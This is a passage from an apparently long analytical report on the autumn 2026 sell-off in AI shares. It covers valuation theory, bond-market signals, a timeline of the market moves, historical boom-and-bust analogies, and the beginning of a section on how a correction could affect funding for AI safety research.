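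State support mainly changes how a project fails. An American neocloud that misses its debt payments can lose its chips to creditors within months. A state bank can extend a loan to a struggling data centre for years, and a government can keep it open for strategic reasons. Matsuoka treats state-funded computing separately because its owners do not need AI revenue to cover its cost. Construction could therefore continue through a downturn, but taxpayers and savers would bear the losses, and the state might keep funding sites that nobody needed.

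Much of China's AI industry also depends on ordinary investors. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are listed companies that, like the American hyperscalers, use money from their other businesses to pay for data centres. Start-ups such as Moonshot need new funding to keep training models. A worldwide fall in technology shares would make it more expensive for all of them to raise money, and a US recession would reduce demand for Chinese exports.

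China's financial exposure is smaller mainly because its companies invest less than a tenth as much in data centres as American companies do. Cheap Chinese open-weight models could increase American losses by holding down the prices that US labs charge. Matsuoka includes this price pressure and circular financing in a crash scenario that he gives a 25% probability.

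## What market prices say, and the sell-off of autumn 2026

Anyone who expects the AI build-out to fail can sell shares or bet against them, and lenders can ask for higher interest. Share and bond prices therefore combine the forecasts of many people who lose money if they are wrong. But prices also reflect the return those people want for taking risk, so it is hard to work out the forecast from the price.

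### What a price can reveal

A share is worth the money its owner expects to receive, discounted for delay and risk. If a company pays out all its profit, and the profit grows at a constant rate forever, then:

price = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth rate)

On 12 November 2026, Nvidia's shares traded at about 12 times its expected earnings for the next year, the lowest ratio since 2012, according to Khaleej Times' *Global AI stocks sink as Nvidia CEO's exit deepens sector selloff* (2026). That price implies profit growth of only 1.7% a year if investors require a 10% return, or 3.7% if they require 12%. Both rates are far below Nvidia's recent growth, so investors probably expected its profits to peak and then fall.

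The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, stood at about 17 times expected earnings on 1 December, its lowest ratio since 2023, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). This does not prove that shares are cheap, because the earnings forecasts assume that AI spending continues. Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can’t Seem to Find Its Footing* reports that, by some estimates, Nvidia and the memory maker Micron produced a third of the index's profit growth in the third quarter. If a cut in AI spending left earnings 20% below forecast, the same share prices would be about 21 times earnings.

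Suppose $100 of a $150 share price reflects expected income, the remaining $50 is a bubble, and investors require a 10% return. They will hold the share only if they expect the $50 to become $55 in a year. With a 20% chance that the bubble bursts before then, it has to reach $68.75 if it survives. This is why bubbles tend to accelerate, and why people who recognise one may still buy.

But nobody can observe the other $100. An analyst who estimates the share's justified value at $80 sees a large bubble, and one who estimates it at $160 sees a bargain. The economist Eugene Fama pointed out that any test of whether prices are right is also a test of the analyst's model of what they should be.

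### A boom and a fall without irrational investors

Shares in a new technology can soar and then fall sharply even if every investor is rational, as Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi showed in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009). In their model, nobody knows at first how productive the technology is. Companies try it on a small scale, and investors learn from the results. A failure at that stage would barely affect the wider economy, so investors who own many different shares demand little extra return for the risk. Good results raise expected profits, which pushes up share prices.

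The same results make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. Once it does, a disappointment would hurt nearly everyone at once, and investors could no longer avoid the risk by owning other shares, so they demand a higher return, which lowers the price.

Suppose a company expects to earn $5 a share next year, its profits grow 3% a year and investors require an 8% return. The formula values the share at $100. Good results then double the expected profit, and the share rises to $200. If the economy adopts the technology, the expected profit might rise to $11 while the required return rises to 11%. The share would then fall 31%, to $137.50, although the company's prospects had improved.

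Investors in the model cannot profit by selling at the peak because they don't know whether the technology will spread. The rise and fall in prices looks predictable only to someone who later looks back at just the technologies that succeeded. Pástor and Veronesi found support for their model in the prices of American railway shares between 1830 and 1861 and of internet shares between 1992 and 2005.

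In the model, AI shares can fall even if AI succeeds, but the model does not fit the autumn of 2026 very well. It predicts that shares in the new technology will move more closely with the rest of the market as adoption becomes likely, but on some of the worst days for AI shares that autumn, most other US shares rose. Companies were also adopting AI too gradually to explain why Nvidia's shares lost a third of their value within two months.

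### What happened after earlier run-ups

In *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You found 40 cases since 1926 in which shares in a US industry had at least doubled within two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of the 40, the industry's shares fell by 40% or more within the next two years. After run-ups of 150%, about 80% of cases ended in a fall of that size.

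Yet the average return after a run-up was not unusually low, because gains in the other industries offset the crashes. The industries that crashed often kept rising for several months first. An investor who sold every industry after its price had doubled would have avoided many crashes but would not have earned more on average. Crashes were more likely when prices had become more volatile or had been rising faster, and when companies had issued many new shares.

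Some of these warning signs were present in 2026. Anthropic's listing in November was the largest ever, breaking the record SpaceX had set in June. The Philadelphia index of chip shares fell more than 43% between its June record and 25 November, according to CNA. That fall counts as a crash by Greenwood and colleagues' definition, but the S&P 500's fall of just over 10% does not.

### What bond yields imply about explosive growth

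Interest rates offer a more direct test of whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish set out the argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, a working paper first circulated in 2023. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so borrowers have to offer more interest to attract savings. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save. Both beliefs raise the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation:

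real interest rate = ρ + θ × growth rate of consumption

Here ρ measures impatience, including the risk of not living to spend the money, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 20% gives 21%. Share prices are harder to interpret, because explosive growth would raise both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them. Chow and colleagues found that higher growth forecasts have been associated with higher long-term real rates, as the equation predicts.

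The table applies the equation to a bond that makes a single payment after 30 years. It assumes that growth is 2% a year unless AI raises it to 20% from the eleventh year.

| Chance of explosive growth | Real yield on the bond |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.2% |
| Certain | 15.0% |

A small chance of explosive growth barely changes the yield, because the bond's fixed payment would be worth very little to people who had become so rich. Buyers therefore care mainly about what the payment is worth if growth stays normal. Yields of a few per cent are strong evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth, but investors could still believe there is a 10% or even a 25% chance of it.

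In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell on ordinary government bonds, inflation-linked government bonds and corporate bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple version of the model above, this means investors lowered their growth forecasts or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely.

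Investors may have thought the new models were useful but been disappointed because they expected better ones. The sample is also small, and other news can move bond yields over several weeks. The models in the study were much weaker than those of 2026, so the result is weak evidence of how investors would respond to a system that could automate AI research.

Ten-year US government bonds yielded about 5% in early December 2026, but this is not evidence that investors have come to expect explosive growth. The yield includes expected inflation, and traders saw a roughly 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates the following week, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Heavy borrowing to build data centres can also push up interest rates, whatever lenders think the data centres will achieve.

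### A diagnosis from May 2026

Wang and Chen (2026) propose combining several kinds of evidence in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*. They would first sort companies by how much they depend on AI, then estimate what each group should be worth. Next they would test whether prices are rising explosively, measure hype and share issuance, and check whether investment in chips and data centres can pay for itself.

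One of their price tests, GSADF, searches for periods in which a higher price predicts faster growth, which it does not in an ordinary price series. Another, LPPL, looks for prices that rise faster than exponentially, with swings that become more frequent as a crash approaches. Both tests can give a false positive when a company's profits are growing explosively, because its share price may then do the same without any bubble.

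Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They consider the leading chipmakers well supported by sales and profits, but see more risk in privately owned labs, application companies with little profit, and speculative data-centre projects.

They reached their verdict without running any of the tests. They give no thresholds for calling something a bubble, and their table of evidence gives both a bubble and a non-bubble interpretation of every item, so almost any result would fit. They also treat Nvidia's revenue as support for its valuation, while recognising that some of the demand may be circular.

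Events since May have matched only part of Wang and Chen's ranking. Data-centre companies with heavy debts fell sharply, as their analysis would suggest. But chipmakers, which they considered safer, also fell sharply, while Anthropic traded well above its offer price by early December. This does not prove them wrong, since prices can fall without there having been a bubble.

### From the October peak to early December

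The S&P 500 and the more technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite both reached record highs on 6 October, although parts of the AI trade had been falling since June. By mid-November, industrial, energy and mining companies that supply the AI build-out had lost $4.2 trillion of market value, almost half of what they had gained in the previous 12 months, according to *FT* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* article by the Azerbaijani outlet Report.

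| Date | Event | Effect on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Late October | Hyperscalers report results | Alphabet falls 13% and Amazon 7% |
| 3 November | US midterm elections | The Nasdaq enters a correction by 6 November |
| 12 November | Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's chief executive | Nvidia falls 10% before the market opens |
| 19 November | Anthropic lists at $83 a share | Its shares briefly reach $115.10 |
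| 20 November | AI shares fall worldwide | The S&P 500 loses 3.7% and enters a correction |
| 23 November | Huang returns to Nvidia | Nvidia leads a sharp rally |
| 25 November | President Trump proposes new tariffs | The Nasdaq-100 touches a 20% fall from its peak |
| 4 December | Report that OpenAI's revenue has stalled | The Nasdaq falls 2.4% |

Troise and Veiga (2026) reported in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* that the S&P 500 closed at 6,910 on 20 November, more than 10% below its record. The chip index lost 10.7% that day. On 25 November, the Nasdaq-100, an index of large Nasdaq-listed companies, briefly fell 20% below its record close but ended down 0.6% for the day. Dell fell 5.7% early that day but finished 0.6% higher.

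Anthropic's shares were even more volatile. They fell to $73.85 on the morning of 25 November and closed at $110.76 on 1 December. The company's long-term prospects cannot have improved by half in six days, so the share price is a very imprecise measure of them. Anthropic's total value is also unclear. The $83 offer price valued it at $1.4 trillion, but The Irish Times reported a value below $1 trillion at just under $75 a share. These figures must be based on different share counts.

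By 4 December, the S&P 500 had recovered to 7,297, which was 5.6% above its close on 20 November and about 6.6% higher than at the start of the year. The Nasdaq had risen 6.9% since 20 November. Nvidia had recovered far less. On 1 December its shares were still about 34% below their October record, and they fell another 7.8% on 4 December.

### Separating the causes

Several pieces of bad news arrived within a few weeks, so no one can say precisely how much each contributed to the sell-off. Comparing how different prices moved on the same day gives some idea of which news mattered. The figures for 12 November are from before the market opened.

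| Date | Nvidia | AMD | Broadcom | Ten-year Treasury yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | −10.3% | +2.0% | +1.4% | – |
| 20 November | −13.8% | −13.3% | −12.1% | Fell from 5.04% to 4.93% |
| 4 December | −7.8% | −8.0% | −7.8% | Fell from 5.08% to 5.01% |

Huang resigned after Nvidia's board began to investigate his relationship with a businesswoman alleged to be a Chinese spy. He has said he does not believe that she was a spy or that he gave her confidential information. On the day he left, shares in Nvidia's rivals AMD and Broadcom rose, as one would expect if the problem was Nvidia's leadership. A week later all three companies' shares fell by similar amounts, so something else was affecting the whole industry. Nvidia's shares rose when Huang returned, but within two days they had lost almost half of the gain, and S&P Global Ratings had put the company's credit rating on watch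 for a possible downgrade.

Nvidia's problems could still affect other companies because it finances so many of its customers. CoreWeave fell 13.6% in early trading on the day Huang resigned. Part of Nvidia's own fall that day was probably due to the expectation that it would miss the 4 December deadline for its quarterly report, but that probably didn't add to the falls in AMD and Broadcom.

In the midterm elections, Democrats won in several states that oppose new data centres, and investors feared that the build-out would become slower and more expensive. Local opposition was already growing. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that planned projects worth an estimated $64 billion came to a halt in the third quarter, before the election. Limits on construction would reduce orders for chips and generators, but they should make existing computing capacity more valuable.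 The steep falls in neocloud shares therefore suggest that investors were worried about more than those limits.

Derek Halpenny, head of global markets research at the Japanese bank MUFG, said that higher interest rates were the real issue and Huang's return a "sideshow", according to The Irish Times. High rates do make the build-out more expensive to finance. But Treasury yields fell on 20 and 25 November and 4 December, all bad days for AI shares. Between 25 November and 2 December, while AI shares were recovering, yields rose from 4.82% to 5.08%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). High rates may have made AI companies vulnerable, but changes in rates do not explain the timing of the falls.

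Tariffs also came too late to start the sell-off. On 25 November, seven weeks after the peak, President Trump proposed new tariffs on 14 trading partners. They could make imported servers more expensive and may explain part of that morning's fall. Shares in the server maker HPE had already fallen 16.3% the day before, although the company had just raised its revenue forecast.

Doubts about the return on AI investment fit more of the sell-off's timing than any other cause. They can explain why suppliers' shares fell in June and why Alphabet's and Amazon's fell in October. Google, Meta and Amazon produced $36.4 billion of free cash flow in the third quarter of 2025 but used up about $45 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. But the companies' results also contained other bad news, including slower growth in Google's search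 business and Amazon's weak forecast for holiday sales.

The clearest evidence comes from 4 December. According to reports that day, OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2, had met a lukewarm reception, and the company's run rate was almost 20% short of its own fourth-quarter goal. CoreWeave fell 12.2% and Oracle, which has a large contract with OpenAI, fell 9.5%. Treasury yields dropped, and most US shares outside technology rose, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026). Anthropic rose 4.1%, according to Kiplinger, so some investors seem to have concluded that customers were moving between labs rather than leaving AI.

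### What lenders are worried about

Bond prices are a better guide than share prices to how much investors fear failure, because a lender gains nothing extra if AI succeeds spectacularly. CoreWeave sold its 2031 bonds in April, and by 25 November they traded at about 72 cents on the dollar. Their yield of almost 18% was roughly 13 percentage points above that of US government bonds. If lenders expected to recover 40% of their money after a default and wanted no reward for taking the risk, that gap would imply about a one-in-five chance of default each year. Because lenders do want such a reward, the chance they expect is probably lower.

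The worry extended to much stronger companies, and the cost of insuring the debt of Oracle, Alphabet and SpaceX against default reached record levels in November. When Huang's return lifted share prices on 23 November, the extra interest on investment-grade corporate bonds barely changed, and it kept rising for Oracle and SpaceX. Lenders therefore seem to have been more worried about debt than about who ran Nvidia.

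### Whether companies have cut their plans

In their latest forecasts, none of the four largest hyperscalers had announced a spending cut because of weak demand for AI. Microsoft made a small reduction in October because of late deliveries, and it expected some of the spending to move into the first half of 2027, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the planned $50 billion, while revenue at its cloud business Azure grew 48%.

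Companies planned to spend much more in 2027. According to UDN, Alphabet expected to spend more than $300 billion, compared with about $200 billion in 2026, although its finance chief said details would come only with the next results. SpaceX planned to increase its investment from $88.1 billion to $278 billion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Bank of America estimated hyperscalers could spend up to $1.16 trillion, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in.

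Most of these plans predate the worst of the sell-off, so they do not show how companies responded to it. Later evidence is limited but mostly suggests that companies kept building. On 1 December, Amazon said it was seeking to raise $13 billion by selling notes that investors can exchange for shares, and Hut 8 announced a $7.2 billion lease with a developer of frontier models. Neoclouds are more likely to have postponed projects, because they depend on lenders who have become much more cautious.

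John Belton, a fund manager at Gabelli Funds, said share prices increasingly reflected a view that hyperscalers' capital spending would peak in 2027 and decline in 2028. If that view is right, computing capacity would grow more slowly well before spending fell, because even flat chip purchases would cut its growth rate by more than half.

### A passing fall or the start of a bust

Investors who regard the sell-off as temporary can point to strong demand. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 12 November 2026) noted that analysts were trimming their forecasts while companies that rent out chips reported having customers lined up for years ahead. Between May and July, PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, and none planned to cut their AI budget. Those answers predate the sell-off, but Anthropic's rapid revenue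 growth in October is consistent with them.

The S&P 500 had also become cheaper relative to expected earnings. BlackRock's research institute advised investors to hold more US shares than usual in 2027 because the fall had created a buying opportunity. On this view, companies with too much debt may fail while stronger ones take over their data centres, and AI capabilities keep improving with little interruption.

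Capital Economics, by contrast, forecast in September 2026 that the bubble would begin to burst in 2027 and that the S&P 500 would fall by at least 20% that year, according to CBS News. Kenneth French replied that in five years people might conclude that investors had been too pessimistic. The autumn sell-off does not settle the matter, because the index lost only about half as much as Capital Economics predicted and then recovered part of the loss.

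The argument for a bust depends more on whether OpenAI can keep paying its suppliers than on the S&P 500. If it could not, and hyperscalers then cut their orders, chipmakers' profits would fall. The low price-to-earnings ratios that make the market look cheap are based on forecast earnings, which would then prove too high.

The evidence up to 4 December fits a loss of confidence in companies that are indebted or depend on OpenAI better than a general fall in demand for AI. If the hyperscalers cut their plans for 2027, that would be much stronger evidence of a bust than another fall in share prices, particularly if they blamed a lack of customers instead of late deliveries.

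## Earlier booms and crash programmes as analogies

Nobody knows yet how the AI build-out will end, so people argue from earlier cases. Those who expect losses usually cite Britain's railway boom or the telecoms boom of the 1990s, while those who expect rapid progress cite the Manhattan Project and Apollo. A precedent is useful only if whatever caused the earlier outcome is also present in AI.

### Britain's railway mania

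Britain's railway boom of the 1840s was much larger relative to the economy than AI investment has been so far. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, puts railway investment in 1847 at £44 million, or 7.3% of GDP. The same share of US GDP in 2026 would be about $2.4 trillion, four times Goldman Sachs's estimate of US AI investment. Nearly all the money came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters.

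British railway companies in the 1840s needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell. Parliament approved 805 miles of railway in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Share prices peaked in the summer of 1845, but investment more than tripled over the next two years as companies built the approved lines. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) reports that the best-known index of railway shares had fallen 64% by the end of 1849. Companies still spent as much in 1850 as in 1845, because finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it. If AI follows the same pattern, higher capital spending in 2027 would not prove that investors were wrong to sell in autumn 2026.

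The railway plans needed far more traffic than Britain could supply. Railway revenue was £6 million in 1845, already more than 1% of GDP. Investors were implicitly counting on about £60 million by 1850 or 1852, which would have been over 10% of GDP, but revenue in 1852 was £15 million.

The new lines also cost too much. Promoters promised to build them for about £20,000 a mile and earn £2,000 a mile each year, or 10% of the cost. Odlyzko finds that construction usually cost 50–100% more than promised, while most new lines seem to have earned £1,000 to £1,500 a mile. Annual revenue was therefore 2.5–5% of the cost, before running expenses.

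The East Anglian Railway did even worse than most. Its promoters planned to build 87 miles for £764,400 and forecast an annual profit of £58,506, a return of 7.7%. By the end of 1848 they had spent £1,247,382 on 68 miles, and revenue in 1855 was only £46,694. If running costs were the share of revenue that the promoters had expected, the profit was about £29,000, a return of 2.4%.

Many histories blame fraud, but Odlyzko concludes that it only hid the railways' losses for a while, and honest accounts would not have brought in more passengers. George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, did falsify accounts and steal from his shareholders. Other companies made their results look better more openly. A railway with 250 miles open might count the revenue from all of them but pay dividends only on the capital for 150, because shares in a new branch received no dividends until the whole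 branch opened. Critics of the hyperscalers' depreciation similarly complain that profits appear too early.

The railway plans implied revenue growth of about 47% a year for six years, but actual growth was 14%. AI revenue would have to grow 58% a year to support the build-out that Van Nieuwerburgh expects by 2032. But AI has two advantages. The $2.3 trillion it would need is about 2% of world output, a much smaller share than the railways needed of Britain's output. And railway revenue was growing by only about 22% a year when share prices peaked, while Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in one quarter.

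### The railway mania that made money

Britain had already had a railway mania in the 1830s, and its investors did well. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) compares the sums involved to about $2 trillion in the US economy of 2010. Share prices collapsed in 1837, but lines started during the boom became profitable a few years later. People concluded that investors had lost confidence too early.

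Railway companies in the 1830s forecast revenue by sending "traffic takers" to count the people and goods already using the roads and canals along a route. The forecasts were remarkably accurate. The same method failed in the 1840s, partly because it left out competition between railways. Investors had learned from experience that critics were too gloomy and forecasts were reliable, but neither was still true in the 1840s.

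Campbell, in *Cross-Section of a ‘Bubble’*, gives investors in the 1840s more credit. He found that share prices correctly anticipated changes in dividends in the short term but not the long term. After he allowed for short-term growth, railway shares were priced much like other shares for almost the whole episode. The two accounts are compatible, because investors can judge next year's profits well and still be badly wrong about the next ten years. The longer forecast matters more for anyone financing a railway or a data centre.

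Railway investors were eventually right about the size of Britain's network. They had expected 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850, but the network reached its peak of about 24,000 miles only in the early 1920s. By 1905, railways earned the equivalent of 6% of GDP. The network helped travellers and manufacturers much more than the people who had bought shares in 1845.

The economist Paul Krugman writes that plunging capital spending after the railway boom pushed Britain into "a nasty recession". Railway investment fell by £31 million between 1847 and 1850, or about 5% of GDP, so the fall must have contributed to the recession. But Britain also had a financial panic in 1847, and violent swings were normal in an economy that still depended heavily on the harvest. Relative to GDP, the direct effect of a 30% cut in US AI investment would be only a tenth as large as that of the fall in railway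 investment.

### Telecoms and the dot-com crash

The telecoms boom of the 1990s was closer in size to today's AI investment. Advisor Perspectives (2025) cites an estimate that US telecoms investment peaked at 1% of GDP, while Tunguz, in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, puts it at 1.2%. Both figures leave out much of what other companies spent on computers and software during the wider technology boom.

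Annual capital spending by listed US telecoms companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to a peak of $121 billion in 2000. They borrowed much of the money. Telecoms companies' share of new US high-yield bonds, the riskier kind, rose from about 15% in 1997 to close to half by 2000. Odlyzko estimates that the new long-distance fibre networks alone cost around $100 billion.

Executives justified the fibre networks by claiming that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, traffic would grow about 300,000-fold in five years, but it was doubling about once a year, which gives 32-fold growth over the same period. Engineers were also learning to send many signals down one fibre at once by using different colours of light, so each fibre could carry much more. In 2002, only 2.7% of the fibre was in use.

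Global Crossing, which had built an international fibre network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July with what was then the largest bankruptcy in US history. The Nasdaq Composite fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and took until 2015 to regain its peak.

Shareholders in stronger companies lost money too. According to The Globe and Mail, seven of the boom's most valuable companies, including Microsoft, Cisco and Intel, together returned minus 60% over the following ten years. Microsoft's profits roughly doubled in that time, but its shareholders did badly because they had paid too much for the stock.

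The fibre stayed in the ground, and new owners could sell capacity cheaply because they had bought the networks for much less than the cost of building them. YouTube launched in 2005, and Netflix began streaming films in 2007. Creative Strategies' *The AI Bubble Question* claims that fibre that looked wildly excessive in 2001 was fully used by 2010. That is hard to verify, because an owner can increase a fibre's capacity by replacing the equipment at each end, but demand clearly caught up with much of the network.

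AI differs most from telecoms in how much of its capacity is in use. Most of the fibre was unused in 2002, while Alphabet was short of computing capacity in autumn 2026. This favours AI, but less than it seems to, because some of the demand comes from labs that are spending investors' money, so full data centres don't show that the final customers will pay enough to cover the cost of the compute.

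New transmission methods let existing fibre carry more data, and better software could likewise let installed AI chips do more work each year. The present chip shortage could then become a glut even if companies stopped buying chips, unless customers found new uses just as quickly.

### Perez's theory of frenzy and deployment

The economist Carlota Perez built a general theory from such episodes in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). As Wladawsky-Berger (2024) explains, she divides each technological revolution into two periods of 20 to 30 years. During the installation period, investors fund start-ups, experiments and new infrastructure. Speculation turns into a bubble, which bursts and leaves the economy stagnant for a time. In the deployment period, the technology becomes commonplace, industries stabilise and the benefits spread.

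According to Burnett's *Understanding Technological Revolutions*, Perez finds this pattern in five revolutions over the last 250 years. The first began with mechanised industry in the 1770s, and the fifth with computers in the 1970s. In an interview summarised by the brokerage Longport, she said she had never seen a golden age arrive without a collapse.

Perez's pattern rests on only five cases. If each revolution had just a 55% chance of following it, all five would still do so about one time in 20. Perez also chose the cases knowing that each technology had transformed the economy, so they are not a random sample. The periods can last anywhere from 20 to 30 years, which leaves a lot of freedom in deciding which crash was the turning point. The railway age had a profitable mania in the 1830s and a ruinous one in the 1840s, and someone applying the theory in 1837 would probably have picked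 the wrong crash.

The theory's forecast also depends on which technological revolution AI belongs to. If AI is the start of a sixth revolution, as in one of Creative Strategies' two scenarios, its crash is still to come. If AI is a late product of the computer revolution, the dot-com crash was already the turning point, and the theory gives no reason to expect another. The theory doesn't predict rapid capability gains in either case, because deployment means that people spend decades learning to use a technology that already works.

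Some writers go further than Perez and argue that bubbles are good for society because they pay for infrastructure that cautious investors would not fund. The Daily Star's *There’s no such thing as a ‘good’ bubble* objects that these writers ignore how severe the busts were. Britain's canal mania brought on the commercial crisis of 1793, and 25 years later one canal in five still could not pay a dividend. The canals did make coal much cheaper to transport. Whether that made up for the crisis depends on how many of them Britain would have built anyway, a little later and with less waste.

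### The AI winters

Railway engineering and the internet kept advancing after their investors lost money. AI fared worse in the periods when its funding fell sharply, which researchers call "AI winters". These are the closest precedents for a financial correction that slows capability gains.

In the usual account, which Techopedia follows, the first AI winter lasted from 1974 to 1980. AI research had relied on government money, such as a $2.2 million US defence grant to MIT in 1963. In 1973 the Lighthill Report, written for a British research council, harshly criticised the field's results, and funders in Britain and the US reduced their support.

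The historian Haigh (2023) argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* that AI grew steadily through the 1970s. Membership of SIGART, the AI group of the main US computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. The labs at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon lost easy government money, according to TWiT, a podcast network that interviewed Haigh, but most researchers worked elsewhere. Membership is an imperfect measure, because a field can gain people while its best-equipped labs achieve less. Still, the 1970s provide only weak evidence that a funding cut stops AI research.

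The late 1980s are a better example. Governments had paid for a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules written down by human specialists. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that when this boom ended, "the real AI winter" began, a slump that lasted two decades.

Expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules did not cover, so funders had good reason to leave. The length of the slump therefore reflects both the loss of funding and a disappointing method. In autumn 2026, by contrast, share prices fell while models were still improving quickly. A closer parallel to the slump would be a year in which models stopped improving and investors left as a result.

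The winter also had some benefits. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that a loss of faith in the dominant approaches "created space for new ideas". Some researchers kept working on neural networks, the technique behind today's models, when few funders were interested.

Computers kept getting faster throughout the 1990s because offices and households were buying them for other purposes, so those researchers gained compute without paying for its development. AI is now the main reason anyone buys the most advanced chips. A long slump in AI spending could therefore slow hardware improvement as well, and a funding cut of the same size might do more damage now than it did then.

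### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in about three years, and Apollo put people on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal. Supporters of other large programmes cite them as proof that spending enough money quickly on one problem can produce a decisive result. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) examined that argument for the US Congress.

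AI already has more than enough money by historical standards. The Manhattan Project cost about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service. That was around 0.9% of one year's GDP at the time, and the same share in 2026 would be about $290 billion. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* covers the whole lunar effort, including robotic missions and the earlier Gemini flights. If that effort had taken the same share of GDP in 2019 as it did at the time, it would have cost $702 billion, or about $1.1 trillion in 2026.

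US AI investment in 2026, at $581 billion, is 1.8% of GDP. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of GDP in their most expensive years. Relative to GDP, AI investment in 2026 is twice the total cost of the Manhattan Project and more than half that of the lunar effort.

But governments paid for both programmes, so neither had to sell anything or stop construction because a lender wanted 18% interest. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* says that Apollo "had the money it needed when it needed it". It adds that few later NASA programmes did, and that most of them missed their original schedules. AI labs have plenty of money while investors are confident, but no guarantee that this funding will continue.

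The Congressional Research Service's third case, heavy US government spending on new energy technology after the oil shocks of the 1970s, is a better match for AI in this respect. Most people consider it less successful than the first two cases. Commercial viability was one of the aims, so a new technology had to work and also compete with cheap fuel. AI companies face the same two tests, since a model can meet every technical goal and still fail to repay its investors because an open-weight rival is cheaper.

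The engineers of the Manhattan Project and Apollo also knew what they were trying to do. Physicists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and a test would show clearly whether a bomb worked. AI has no agreed end point, but the steady link between compute and performance lets the labs roughly forecast what more money will buy, which most research programmes cannot do. That makes the comparison with Apollo more reasonable for AI than it would be for a cure for cancer.

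Apollo also shows that a crash programme can lose its funding after it succeeds. The Moon landings ended in 1972 because the government had achieved its goal and saw little reason to keep paying. Haigh calls the programme a "widely misunderstood model for spectacular innovation".

A government could take over some of the funding if private investors left. But a programme on the scale of Apollo's peak year, about $130 billion in 2026, would replace less than a quarter of current US AI investment.

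### What would be left after an AI bust

The railway and telecoms cases offer some comfort, because those who lost money left useful infrastructure behind. The table compares both cases with AI. *Financing the AI boom* (BIS, 2026) predicted AI's shift towards debt financing.

| | British railways, 1840s | US telecoms, 1990s | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life of the assets | Many decades | Decades for fibre, less for the equipment at each end | About five years for chips, 20 for buildings |
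| Debt | Mostly shares, some borrowing | Heavy, much of it in high-yield bonds | About half from hyperscalers' cash, with debt growing |
| Use of capacity at the peak | Too little traffic: revenue per mile fell 27% from 1845 to 1848 | 2.7% of fibre in use in 2002 | Close to full, with shortages |
| Who lost money | Shareholders, mostly private individuals | Shareholders and bondholders | So far, mainly shareholders and neocloud bondholders |
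| What remained | A national network, three times as long | Cheap fibre | After a bust: buildings, power connections, ageing chips and trained models |

Demand has to catch up before the assets wear out. By Odlyzko's figures, revenue per mile on Britain's railways did not return to its 1845 level until 1856, and demand for fibre took about nine years to catch up if Creative Strategies is right. Unlike track and cable, chips with a five-year life would wear out before then. After nine years, the equipment in the $41 billion data centre described earlier would be worth nothing. The buildings and power infrastructure would still be worth about $7 billion, so only 17% of the original investment would remain for the next owner, however cheaply they bought it.

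*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models AI companies as competitors for a few dominant positions and estimates that they invest about 50% more than would be best for society. Because the hardware is specialised, owners who had to sell in a bust would find few buyers outside the industry, and the more they had borrowed, the larger their losses would be.

The comparison is less bleak for two reasons. Owners usually retire chips because better ones have made them unprofitable to run, and fewer better chips would come out in a bust, so old chips might stay profitable for more than five years. Trained models and published algorithms also don't wear out. A company starting again after a long slump would still have that knowledge, the buildings and the grid connections, but it would have to buy most of its computing power again.

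## AI safety research after a financial correction

People would keep using trained models after a correction, and researchers would still have to find out whether those models were safe. Philanthropists, AI labs and governments pay for most of that research. Many of the philanthropists made their fortunes in technology, so a correction could shrink both their budgets and the labs'.

### Who pays for safety research

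Philanthropic funding was growing quickly before the sell-off. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the charitable funding platform Manifund, covers 13 funders. Their listed grants total about $566 million for 2025, and together they expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Many of the figures are guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give through each other.

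| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Link to AI wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
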